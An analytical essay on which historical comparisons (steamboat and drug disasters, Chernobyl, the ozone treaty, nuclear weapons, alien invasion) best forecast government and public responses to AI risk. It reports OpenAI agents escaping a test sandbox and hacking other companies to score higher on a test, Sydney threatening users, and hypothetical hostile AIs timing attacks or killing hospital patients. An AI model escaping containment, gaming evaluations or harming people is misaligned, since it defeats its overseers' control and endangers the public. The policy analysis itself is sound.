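# Nuclear weapons, pandemics or alien invasion: which comparisons predict how governments and the public will respond to AI risk

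## How a comparison with the past becomes a forecast

Forecasters try to predict whether governments will respond to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) before it causes a disaster, only after one, or not in time at all. These risks range from attacks people carry out with an AI system's help to loss of control, where people can no longer stop or correct the system. No government has yet faced the worst of these, so forecasters argue from other threats, some historical and some imagined.

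Each comparison suggests a different response to AI risk. Industrial accidents suggest that governments write safety rules after people have died. Nuclear weapons suggest that leaders recognize a dangerous technology early and then race each other to acquire it. Pandemics suggest a short panic followed by neglect. An alien invasion, which exists only in fiction, suggests that rival powers would unite.

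People draw different lessons from the same threat. In *Warning shots*, Krueger (2026) compares AI risk to an alien invasion because he expects leaders to act early once they see that their own lives are at stake. In *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse Is As Preposterous*, Omaar (2023) used the same comparison to dismiss the idea of preparing. Omaar was answering a one-sentence statement in which AI executives and researchers urged policymakers to treat AI as urgently as nuclear war and pandemics, so both sides of that dispute were arguing by comparison.

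### From past cases to a forecast

The formal version of this reasoning is reference class forecasting. A reference class is the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that set. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished information about a particular case from information about its class. An editor considering a new novel, for example, has information about the case (its author, style and plot) and about the class (the sales of novels in general). People rely heavily on information about the case, even when they have little of it, and neglect information about the class.

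Scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even though they remember their earlier delays. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy. A building opens on time only if no delivery comes late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance that at least one happens may be large, and people who picture the plan step by step overlook this. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* summarises an experiment in which Japanese students expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They could have predicted this from memory, since they said, when asked, that they had finished similar work in the past one day before the deadline.

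A forecast from the record of similar cases goes by the name of the outside view, and one from the details of the case at hand is the inside view. The planning scholar Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, gives the outside view three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past cases, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a real comparison.
2. Establish how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
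3. Place the new case in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years.

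The method gives a numerical forecast when the data are better. Flyvbjerg found that rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than their planners forecast. The promoters of a planned tram line in Edinburgh estimated that it would cost about £320 million, including a reserve for overruns. Consultants reviewed the plan in 2004 and calculated from the record of earlier rail projects that the budget would need to be £400 million to have an 80% chance of covering the cost.

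Kahneman and Tversky's own version had five steps, and the extra ones matter more for politics than for trams. They asked the forecaster to make an intuitive estimate as well, and then to pull it toward the class average:

forecast = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here *r* measures how well such estimates have predicted outcomes, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. If the editor correctly picks which of two manuscripts will sell better in 80% of cases, *r* is roughly 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1), and the forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. If *r* were 0, the forecast would be the average of 4,000, whatever the editor expected.

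Forecasts of what governments will do seem to lie near that bottom end. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, had experts predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. As the working paper describes, other experts listed as many similar cases as they could, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator then derived the forecasts, which were right 46% of the time. The figure rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one.

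So comparison helps even with political decisions, though most experts who used it were still more likely to be wrong than right, and those in the 60% group may have known more to begin with. Training brings a smaller gain. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of instruction against common biases improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored over four years. If a forecaster's feel for the particular case adds this little, the forecast must come mostly from the class average, and its accuracy then depends almost entirely on which class the forecaster picked.

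### The reference class problem

Any case belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which class is used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Many of them think it affects only the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other main interpretations of probability face versions of it, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief.

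Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, asks how long Kim Jong-un, the ruler of North Korea, will live. Male life expectancy there is 68. One of Kim's brothers died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Perhaps dictators are a better reference class than relatives. The class could also be narrowed to dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's ruler Gaddafi died after giving up his weapons programme, which fits Kim very well but includes nobody else.

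Kahneman and Tversky had already noted that a wide reference class gives solid statistics about cases that may have little to do with the one being forecast, while narrowing the class makes the comparison closer but leaves hardly any statistics. They added that long-term forecasts never have directly relevant data, because the outcomes that matter have not happened yet.

Statistics can only partly solve the problem of choosing a reference class. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that purely statistical tools can efficiently shrink the problem for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for a single individual. The response of governments to AI is a single case. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman left the choice of a class to Flyvbjerg as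 the expert, and guessed that Flyvbjerg would advise consulting more than one. If the classes agree, the forecast is probably about right. For AI they disagree, which in Kahneman's words means "you need to do some more thinking".

### Reference class tennis

People often then argue about which examples belong in the reference class. Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, describes "reference class tennis", in which one side insists that an example belongs and the other denies it, much as political parties claim good news for themselves and attribute bad news to their opponents.

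The phrase comes from a long argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. In October 2005 they were debating on a mailing list whether anyone could forecast the arrival of AI from past cases. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that the outside view needs cases that are close to repeated draws from one source, as school curricula are. Analogies are different, he wrote, and people tend to choose them once they know what they want to conclude. Hanson had suggested taking all the occasions on which someone predicted an event and said that nothing like it had ever happened, and counting how often such events came about. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson must have had a good idea of the result when he picked that class, and asked why he had not picked predictions by people whose names end in N.

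Hanson (2005) replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that a forecaster can run a statistical analysis on any set of cases, and that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it. He also quoted research warning that people treat their important decisions as unique even when they have information about similar ones.

*"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) compares three reference classes for runaway AI progress. A commenter had grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly come true 0% of the time. Hanson had grouped it with rare jumps in the speed of growth, such as farming and industry, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky himself proposed changes as deep as the origin of life, from which he would conclude that anyone expecting continuity will look foolish. He pointed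 out that whatever happens, somebody's class will seem obvious in hindsight. He preferred to reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with a statistic. He wrote that there is no sharp line between inside and outside views, and that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's categories are. The two were closer on procedure than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky wanted to list the underlying events without their labels and see how much they imply about the new case. Hanson wanted each side to state what its categories leave out and how well they have worked before.

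Yudkowsky seems right to distrust hand-picked reference classes, and Hanson seems right to reply that judging a case from its details alone often works worse. But they were debating a technology, and forecasts about governments are somewhat better supported, because roughly the same kinds of legislatures, ministries and armies respond each time, however strange the threat.

Armstrong's solution is to find the mechanism behind a pattern. If officials reward schools for higher test scores, scores rise, but learning may not. This happens because the schools control the measure and gain from inflating it. Knowing this also helps us predict where the pattern won't hold, such as with a nation's economic output, since no single shoe factory gains by faking its sales to distort that figure. Similarly, it is more useful to ask what moved governments to respond to nuclear weapons and pandemics, and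 whether AI shares it, than to ask whether AI "is" a nuclear weapon or a virus. Possible causes include leaders' fear for their own lives and visible deaths.

### Notice, action and effective action

A comparison may predict notice, action or effective action, and disputes about AI often confuse the three. Notice means that the public or its leaders come to see a threat as real and serious. Action means that somebody responds to it, for example by passing a law, spending money, signing a treaty or starting a war. Effective action reduces the danger. A man who smells gas in his kitchen and opens a window has noticed the threat and acted, but his action isn't effective if he leaves the cooker's tap on and the gas keeps coming.

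Governments can notice a threat and respond forcefully, but still fail to address it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recall that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by toppling the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) counts an alarming event as a success only if it leads to effective action. Its conditions for this include that the event is sudden, vivid and clearly caused by AI, that people turn against further AI development instead of calling for more of it as a defence, and that a workable policy with well-placed advocates is ready at the time.

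Evidence that a response has reached one of the three stages is weak evidence that it will reach the next. Some elected officials have noticed AI risk. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, another page of the same supplement, quotes one who called artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all tasks) "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Such a speech shows only that the official has noticed the danger. Similarly, nuclear weapons could be a good guide to how fast leaders notice a danger but a poor guide to whether they reduce it. A forecaster may therefore need different reference classes for different stages of the response.

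### Second chances, warnings and who responds

A risk is recoverable if its first disaster leaves a society able to learn and correct its course. The risk of a plane crash is recoverable in this sense even if everyone on board dies, because investigators can study the wreck. Yudkowsky and Soares credit such investigations with keeping fatal accidents in American aviation below one per twenty million flight hours. A risk is all-or-nothing if its first full disaster leaves nobody able to correct the mistake, as when a climber without a rope loses his grip.

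Every historical reference class of disasters is limited to recoverable ones, because an all-or-nothing disaster would have left no government whose response anyone could count. Flyvbjerg concedes more generally that a forecast from precedent may miss outcomes that lie outside all precedents. It is therefore hard to infer from past accidents whether leaders behave differently when they know they will get no second chance.

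A warning shot is an event that reveals a larger danger while doing limited harm, early enough to act on. *Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a routine blood test at work that showed its writer had high levels of fat in his blood. He learned nothing new about his diet, but the figures made the future feel real, and he changed his habits almost at once. Societies may respond differently, because an explosion that warns one government of a danger may show another a weapon it could have. Kidd (2022), in *How will the world respond to "AI x-risk warning shots"*, asks whether responses to Hiroshima and COVID-19 allow any inference about AI, and whether an event like Hiroshima leads states by default to build their own deterrents.

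It also matters whether elites or the public heed the warning. Elites here are the people whose decisions bind others: heads of government, legislators, senior officials, military leaders and the heads of large firms. The public can press them through votes, protest and purchases, but cannot itself sign a treaty or shut down a data centre. Elites may ignore a danger until the public presses them hard enough, but they have their own reasons to act if it also threatens them, just as a landlord has reason to fix a faulty boiler in the building where he lives.

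## The view that governments act only after a disaster

The old saying "regulation is written in blood" means that legislatures seldom pass safety laws until people have died. On this view, serious AI law will have to wait until an AI system has killed people or done damage on a similar scale. People who expect this often call such a disaster an "AI Chernobyl", after the Soviet nuclear reactor that exploded in April 1986.

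*AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expects an AI disaster soon. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he told an interviewer in November 2026. He meant an AI-powered attack on energy systems that cuts power long enough to bring down electricity grids or the world's financial system. He thought the world could recover, and that the shock would make its leaders, except Donald Trump, take notice.

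In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls an unnamed chief executive of an AI company telling him that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because governments would then regulate. Russell urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk now. The hope for a smaller disaster is so common among campaigners that Holly Elmore, founder of the protest group PauseAI US, wrote an essay against it. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) says she has lost count of how often someone on her own side has told her "we just have to hope for warning shots".

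American steamboat law is a good example of what these people expect. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, describes three wrecks and the laws that followed them. In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed its first steamboat safety act that year, but the act required inspectors to make sure boilers were safe and did not define "safe". In July 1852 at least 70 people died on the *Henry Clay*, which had been carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats while racing a rival. Thirty-three days later Congress required boiler tests and licences for pilots and engineers, but it left inspection to local officials. In April 1865 the overloaded *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis, killing more than 1,700 people. Congress created a national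 inspection service in 1871, 33 years after its first act, and steamboat safety needed no further overhaul on that scale.

### How an event becomes a law

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard explanation in the 1980s, after several years of interviewing officials and lobbyists in Washington. He described three streams that mostly run separately: problems that officials worry about, policies that specialists have already worked out, and politics (elections, public mood and who holds office). A law becomes likely when someone joins all three. Kingdon called the chance to do this a policy window. A disaster or an election can open one, but it usually closes within months, so an advocate who starts drafting after the disaster may be too late.

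Thomas Birkland calls the disasters that open such windows focusing events, meaning sudden, rare and harmful events that draw public and official attention to a problem. The public learns of a focusing event at almost the same time as officials, who therefore have little time to present it favourably. As attention to the issue rises, so does criticism of the existing policy. Groups that want change use the criticism to recruit members, protest and testify, while those who benefit from the existing policy must defend it or play the event down. A student's summary of Birkland's work on MIT OpenCourseWare describes power shifting toward the groups that want change, but they may still lose, since attention only ensures that their case is heard.

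Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, tested this view on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He analysed testimony to Congress and, according to a summary on MIT OpenCourseWare, coded each speaker's affiliation and tone, among other qualities. In the model, as described in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, how far attention rises after a disaster depends on media coverage, deaths and damage, the disaster's scope, how many speakers mobilise to discuss it, and their attitude to current policy.

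The four kinds of disaster had quite different politics. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The spill itself killed nobody, but the damage was highly visible, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over a law on cleaning up oil spills. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 led to less concrete results. Birkland argues that this was because people could not see the effects and the debate was already highly polarised.

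The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes because, according to the slides, earthquakes involve more politics. Witnesses who spoke to Congress about a specific earthquake mostly discussed relief for its victims, but those who spoke about earthquakes in general mostly discussed the national programme for reducing the danger. Hurricane witnesses mostly discussed relief in both cases. A standing community of seismologists and engineers argued for prevention between earthquakes, while hurricanes had no lobby as strong.

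Even so, prevention received little funding overall. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* reports that from 1988 to mid-1996 the main federal grant programme for reducing future damage spent less than 2% of what the government spent on general disaster relief. A community had to suffer a disaster before it could receive the money. One study found that each dollar spent on prevention brought four dollars in benefits, but politicians gained more from handing out relief quickly.

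If AI politics works the same way, the kind of accident will matter as much as its size. A brownout that engineers traced to an AI system only after months of argument would resemble Three Mile Island more than the *Exxon Valdez*.

### Drugs and reactors

In 1937 American drug law still dated from 1906. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* describes how that law punished false statements about a medicine's ingredients but did not require makers to show that their medicines were safe. Officials had to find dangerous products after they had gone on sale. A bill to replace the law had reached the Senate in June 1933, but opposition from drug makers helped delay it for four years.

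The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, and wanted a liquid version. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting and poisonous solvent. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test it for toxicity, and no law required it to. The company began shipping the product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, in September 1937.

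In October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths among patients who had taken it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to trace the bottles, and they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons the company had made. The few gallons that patients drank killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children. The agency could seize the rest only because the name "elixir" falsely implied that the product contained alcohol, and the sale would have been legal if the company had called it a "solution".

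President Roosevelt signed the new drug law on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports. A company now had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and could go ahead if the FDA did not object within a set period, normally 60 days. The case fits Kingdon's account closely, because the deaths drew attention to the problem when reformers already had a bill waiting. It is less certain how much of the reform was due to the disaster, since the Senate had already passed a version of the bill in March 1937 and some reform might have become law anyway. But that version did not require evidence of safety before sale, which later became the most important part of the law. Legislators added that requirement after the deaths.

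*Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) recounts how the FDA assigned the pharmacologist Frances Kelsey in 1960 to review thalidomide, a sedative that West Germany had approved in 1957. She kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence and never approved it. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide but few in the United States. Congress still tightened the law in October 1962. The main new requirement was proof that a drug works, which a senator had been pursuing before the scandal, even though the problem with thalidomide was that it was unsafe. A disaster gives legislators an opening to pass whatever policy is ready, whether or not it addresses what went wrong. Birkland makes a similar complaint in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* about how Congress reorganised emergency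 management after September 11.

Chernobyl led to less regulation than its popularity as a precedent suggests. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after instruments in Sweden had detected the radiation. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a treaty that obliges states to report such accidents quickly. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987, and Italy closed its plants. France kept its reactors and built more. Soviet engineers modified other reactors of the same design and kept them running, and the last one at Chernobyl ran until December 2000. By analogy, a comparable AI disaster would lead to bans in a few countries and a duty to report accidents, while the leading developers continued their work.

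| Event | Harm | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moselle*, 1838 | About 150 dead or missing | First steamboat act | 10 weeks |
| *Henry Clay*, 1852 | At least 70 dead | Second steamboat act | 33 days |
| *Sultana*, 1865 | Over 1,700 dead | National inspection service | About 6 years |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Over 100 dead | Evidence of safety before sale | 8 months |
| Thalidomide, 1961 | Over 10,000 children harmed, few in the US | Proof that drugs work | 11 months |
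| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 dead within months, cancers later | Treaty on reporting accidents | 5 months |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Polluted coastline | Oil spill law | 17 months |

The number of deaths does not predict how quickly a government responds. The *Sultana* disaster killed the most people at once but drew the slowest response, in a country that was just ending a civil war. Governments can take much longer to respond to deaths that come one at a time. More than 40,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads by the mid-1960s, when Congress passed the first broad federal law on car safety.

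### When people acted first

A list like this one cannot show that governments act only after disasters, because it includes only disasters that led to laws. A fair test would also count disasters that changed nothing and laws passed before any disaster. Those laws are easy to miss because a prevented disaster has no date or death toll.

The Montreal Protocol belongs in that group. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, based on laboratory chemistry and forecasts of skin cancer, before any harm had been observed. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third.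 Two years later governments agreed at Montreal to halve CFC production by the end of the century, and they later agreed to phase it out completely. Research flights over Antarctica did not confirm that CFCs were causing the ozone loss until after the signing.

Nobody at Montreal could identify a person killed by ozone loss. Defenders of the disaster view can reply that the ozone hole was a focusing event, since it was sudden, alarming and easy to picture. That seems right for the treaty, but not for the spray-can ban, which came seven years before anyone reported the hole. The treaty also had an advantage that AI rules lack, because only a few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support limits while it worked on substitutes.

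The scientists who met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 had even less evidence. Biologists had just learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease, though no one had fallen ill. In 1974, a group of leading researchers asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments. About 140 people then met at Asilomar to agree on the conditions for resuming them, and they matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as no harm appeared.

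Asilomar shows that people sometimes restrain a technology because of an argument alone. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, because the researchers restrained themselves, one agency funded much of the work, and there was hardly any industry yet to object. Congress debated several bills on recombinant DNA research in the late 1970s and passed none.

Legislatures sometimes act before a disaster, though not always wisely. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* describes an 1865 British law that required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle and limited speeds to four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament had heard of some fatal accidents with heavy steam engines, but it was also under pressure from railway and horse-carriage interests, and the law held back the lighter motor cars that came later. The article also discusses a California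 bill on advanced AI that the legislature passed in 2024, before any AI catastrophe, but the governor vetoed.

An event that harms no one can also prompt a government to act. For example, *Warning shots* credits the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 with a surge in American research spending. That spending was meant to speed up the technology, which is not what people waiting for an AI Chernobyl want.

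Deaths are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for governments to act. Still, legislatures rarely override a profitable industry until a vivid event forces the issue onto their agenda. Nobody seems to have counted both the laws passed before a disaster and those passed after one, so there is no reliable estimate of how common this pattern is.

### Whether a survivable disaster comes first

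Applied to AI, the view also assumes that a warning shot bad enough to move governments comes first and leaves time for a law to take effect. Hinton's forecast depends on this assumption. He expects the world to recover from the brownout he forecasts, but *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) also quotes him as saying that there is a significant chance of AI exterminating humanity. It reports that he thinks AI systems that design their own successors are close. If so, even the eight months that the drug law took might be too long. Eric Schmidt has pointed to a much longer delay. Al-Sibai's *Former Google CEO Warns AI Could Endanger Humanity Within Five Years* quotes him as saying that it took 18 years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki to get a treaty on nuclear tests.

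The best reason to expect a survivable disaster first is that early AI systems will be clumsy. A system with a bad goal and poor judgement could try to defeat humanity without having the many abilities it would need to succeed. Companies and criminals will also give flawed systems jobs they cannot do safely, and these systems could cause an accident in a hospital or a power station without being hostile. Earlier in 2026, AI agents attacked or tampered with government and company systems. Hinton cited these incidents as a cause for concern, and they were failures of roughly this sort.

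Simple statistics support the argument. Suppose that 100 hostile AI systems each need six years of preparation to succeed, and that their estimates of the time needed average six years, with a standard deviation of one year. The lowest estimate would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so the first attack would come after about three and a half years, from a system little more than half ready. With three systems, the first attack would come after a little over five years, from a system that was nearly ready.

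The result therefore depends on the number of independent estimates. AI companies run many copies of a few models, and copies of one model would probably share its mistakes, so the number may be closer to three than to 100. The argument also fails if abilities improve so fast that a capable system appears before less capable ones have acted, or if the systems are cautious enough to wait until they are nearly certain of success. It is stronger for accidents and human misuse, which do not depend on whether an AI system chooses to wait.

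Some AI failures may also be too clumsy to alarm anyone. A comment under Elmore's essay quotes the writer Gwern Branwen on Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that threatened its users in 2023. Sydney could not carry out its threats, so people shared them as jokes and Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to patch. Branwen argues that a failed attack looks amateurish by its nature, and that anyone who wants to ignore it can point out that nothing bad happened.

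Elmore doubts that even a deadly AI failure would be a clear enough warning. She imagines an AI system that controls intensive care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled on another explanation. She argues that such an event would work as a warning only if people already knew what it would mean, recognised it quickly and saw what to do next.

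## The view that leaders will act early, as they would against an alien invasion

People might act before an AI disaster happens if they already understood what one would mean. David Krueger, a computer scientist, expects this of the powerful in particular. He spent six months helping to set up the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, left in early 2024, and now runs Evitable, an organisation that wants governments to end the race to build superintelligence. According to Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. In September 2026 he said that slowing AI development would not be enough (Vennavally-Rao, *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, 2026).

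In his post *Warning Shots: A Theory*, Krueger explains why he expects leaders to act early. He published it on or after 28 July 2026, since it mentions *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement released that day. In the statement, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

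### Krueger's argument

Krueger is hopeful partly because he has watched people become more concerned about AI for more than 15 years, and the change has been very fast since the start of 2026. He also thinks job losses could turn voters against AI even if no system ever escaped control. In his view, people who ignore the problem are mostly distracted or misinformed, so an open letter or a fairly harmless incident can persuade them to take it seriously.

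His theory is that anyone who expects governments to wait for deaths has chosen the wrong reference class. The argument runs as follows:

1. A single AI incident could kill everyone.
2. A smaller disaster that people survive may not come first.
3. Politicians and other powerful people would die along with everyone else.
4. If they realise this, they will take AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power.

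In most of the cases people cite, politicians could wait without much risk to themselves. A senator in 1838 could put off a steamboat law without expecting to die as a result. Krueger suspects that some politicians would have preferred never to act, and gave in only to public outcry. He thinks nuclear weapons are perhaps the best real comparison for AI, because governments seem to have understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone exploded one. His fictional comparison is an alien invasion.

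Yudkowsky and Soares go further in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence would give no warning, because humanity would already have lost by the time it faced such an opponent. They say any warning would have to come from a much less capable system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could reply that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better defence against pandemics. A leader who accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would have no reason to wait for a warning before acting.

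The claim that self-preservation will make powerful people act is easier to check, because some of them have understood the danger for years. The heads of AI companies would die too, and they know the technology better than politicians do. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and his company kept building more capable systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called this the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and said it forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He had accepted the argument about extinction years earlier, but he paused training only after the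 breach, and only temporarily.

Krueger reasonably replies that a company that stops alone mostly gives its lead to its competitors, whereas a government can stop all the companies in its territory at once. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for something close to this. But governments also compete with each other, and Mattila writes that most governments have seemed more concerned with keeping their lead in AI.

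Much of Krueger's forecast depends on the words "if they realise this". He regards inattention and false beliefs as fixable. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because whenever a president fails to act, Krueger can say that the president has not understood yet. A fair test would have to measure understanding separately, for instance by asking legislators in private how likely they think AI is to kill them and comparing their answers with their votes. Krueger doesn't rely on leaders to work it out unaided. In a March 2026 commentary for Fortune, he urged the public to demand protection from AI companies and from the government (Krueger, 2026).

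One reader objected, in a comment under the post, that most people's beliefs are emotional and change when something visceral happens. The reader wrote that people find it hard to learn from history and harder still to learn from abstract predictions. But the reader thought that a detailed scenario, a film or perhaps a video game could be enough to change people's beliefs without anyone dying, because a warning only has to feel real.

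This view has some precedent. In October 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed, although he had received briefings on nuclear war for years. Altman's reaction to the Hugging Face breach also fits the reader's view, but two men's accounts of their own feelings are weak evidence compared with surveys and experiments.

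### An older argument for hope

Krueger's theory answers a question that Luke Muehlhauser raised in 2013, when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studied AI risk. He asked whether the world's elites would handle the creation of human-level AI "just fine" without special efforts. He wrote out an argument that they would and credited its basic structure to another researcher, Carl Shulman. He did not endorse the argument and noted that Shulman might not either.

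On this view, elites will probably take safety measures if they can see AI coming. When the argument was made, they had already acted on asteroid risk and were spending heavily on climate change. Selfish people and rival nations also have a better reason to cooperate on AI than on climate change, because reducing AI risk is in their own interest.

On this view, leaders probably will see AI coming, because new ideas in the field often take years of tweaking to pay off, and performance in areas such as speech and vision had mostly improved smoothly. Leaders will therefore take safety measures, and these will work. Those who cannot judge the science can follow simple rules, such as listening to Nobel Prize winners. Early AI systems could help make later ones safe, and arms races are not impossible to overcome.

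Muehlhauser was not much comforted, partly because he thought that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning. His examples included the Iraq War and the 2008 financial crisis. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10%, and he expected the safety measures to fall short. These doubts compound because every step has to hold for this route to succeed. For example, if visible signals have an 85% chance of appearing, leaders who see them have a 70% chance of taking serious measures, and those measures have a 50% chance of being enough, the chance of success is 0.85 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 30%.

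The step about signals has held up well so far, since AI has improved in public and AI agents have misbehaved in ways that made the news. The rule about Nobel Prizes has worked less well. Hinton and Demis Hassabis both won Nobel Prizes in 2024, but Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which builds some of the most capable systems. A president who consulted both would hear that the danger is serious, but would also see that one of them is building the technology.

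In a follow-up, *Elites and AI* (2013), Muehlhauser answered his question with "probably not" and collected other people's opinions, warning that they were not a representative sample. The cryptographer Wei Dai imagined elites scrambling at the last minute to slow AI down, probably too late. The researcher Paul Christiano was more hopeful. He expected each problem of controlling AI to be only slightly harder than the ones before it, and the consequences of failure only slightly worse, so people would get practice. This is nearly the opposite of Krueger's view, because Christiano expects people to learn from a series of failures they survive. A leader who agrees with Christiano has less reason to be afraid, and so less reason to act early.

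### Who compares AI to aliens, and why

Reagan made the idea of an alien invasion famous in diplomacy. During the Geneva summit of November 1985, he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took a walk with only their interpreters. Smithsonian magazine's *Reagan and Gorbachev Agreed to Pause the Cold War* recounts that Gorbachev revealed in 2009 that Reagan had asked him whether they could set aside their differences if the world faced an invasion. We Are The Mighty quotes Gorbachev's account, in which Reagan asked whether the Soviets would help if "someone from outer space" attacked the United States. Gorbachev said there was no doubt about it, and Reagan promised the same.

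Reagan went on using the idea for years. According to Now I Know's *Reagan and Gorbachev’s Green Pact*, Colin Powell, who later became his national security adviser, would mutter "Here come the little green men" whenever it came up. Reagan's best-known use of the idea was in an address to the United Nations on 21 September 1987 (Hammons, 2015, *Reagan’s 1987 UN speech on ‘alien threat’ resonates now*). He said that the world's differences would quickly vanish "if we were facing an alien threat from outside this world". His speechwriters had tried to cut the passage, but Greenewald, who examined the drafts at the Reagan Library, found a note in Reagan's handwriting that kept it in.

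Reagan then asked the delegates whether an alien force was already among them, by which he meant war. flyingpenguin's *Ronald Reagan Speech Suggests Aliens Among Us* takes the line as an attack on people who favour war, and criticises it for sounding like scapegoating. On either reading, Reagan was using the invasion to make the Cold War seem minor, not predicting how governments would respond to a new danger.

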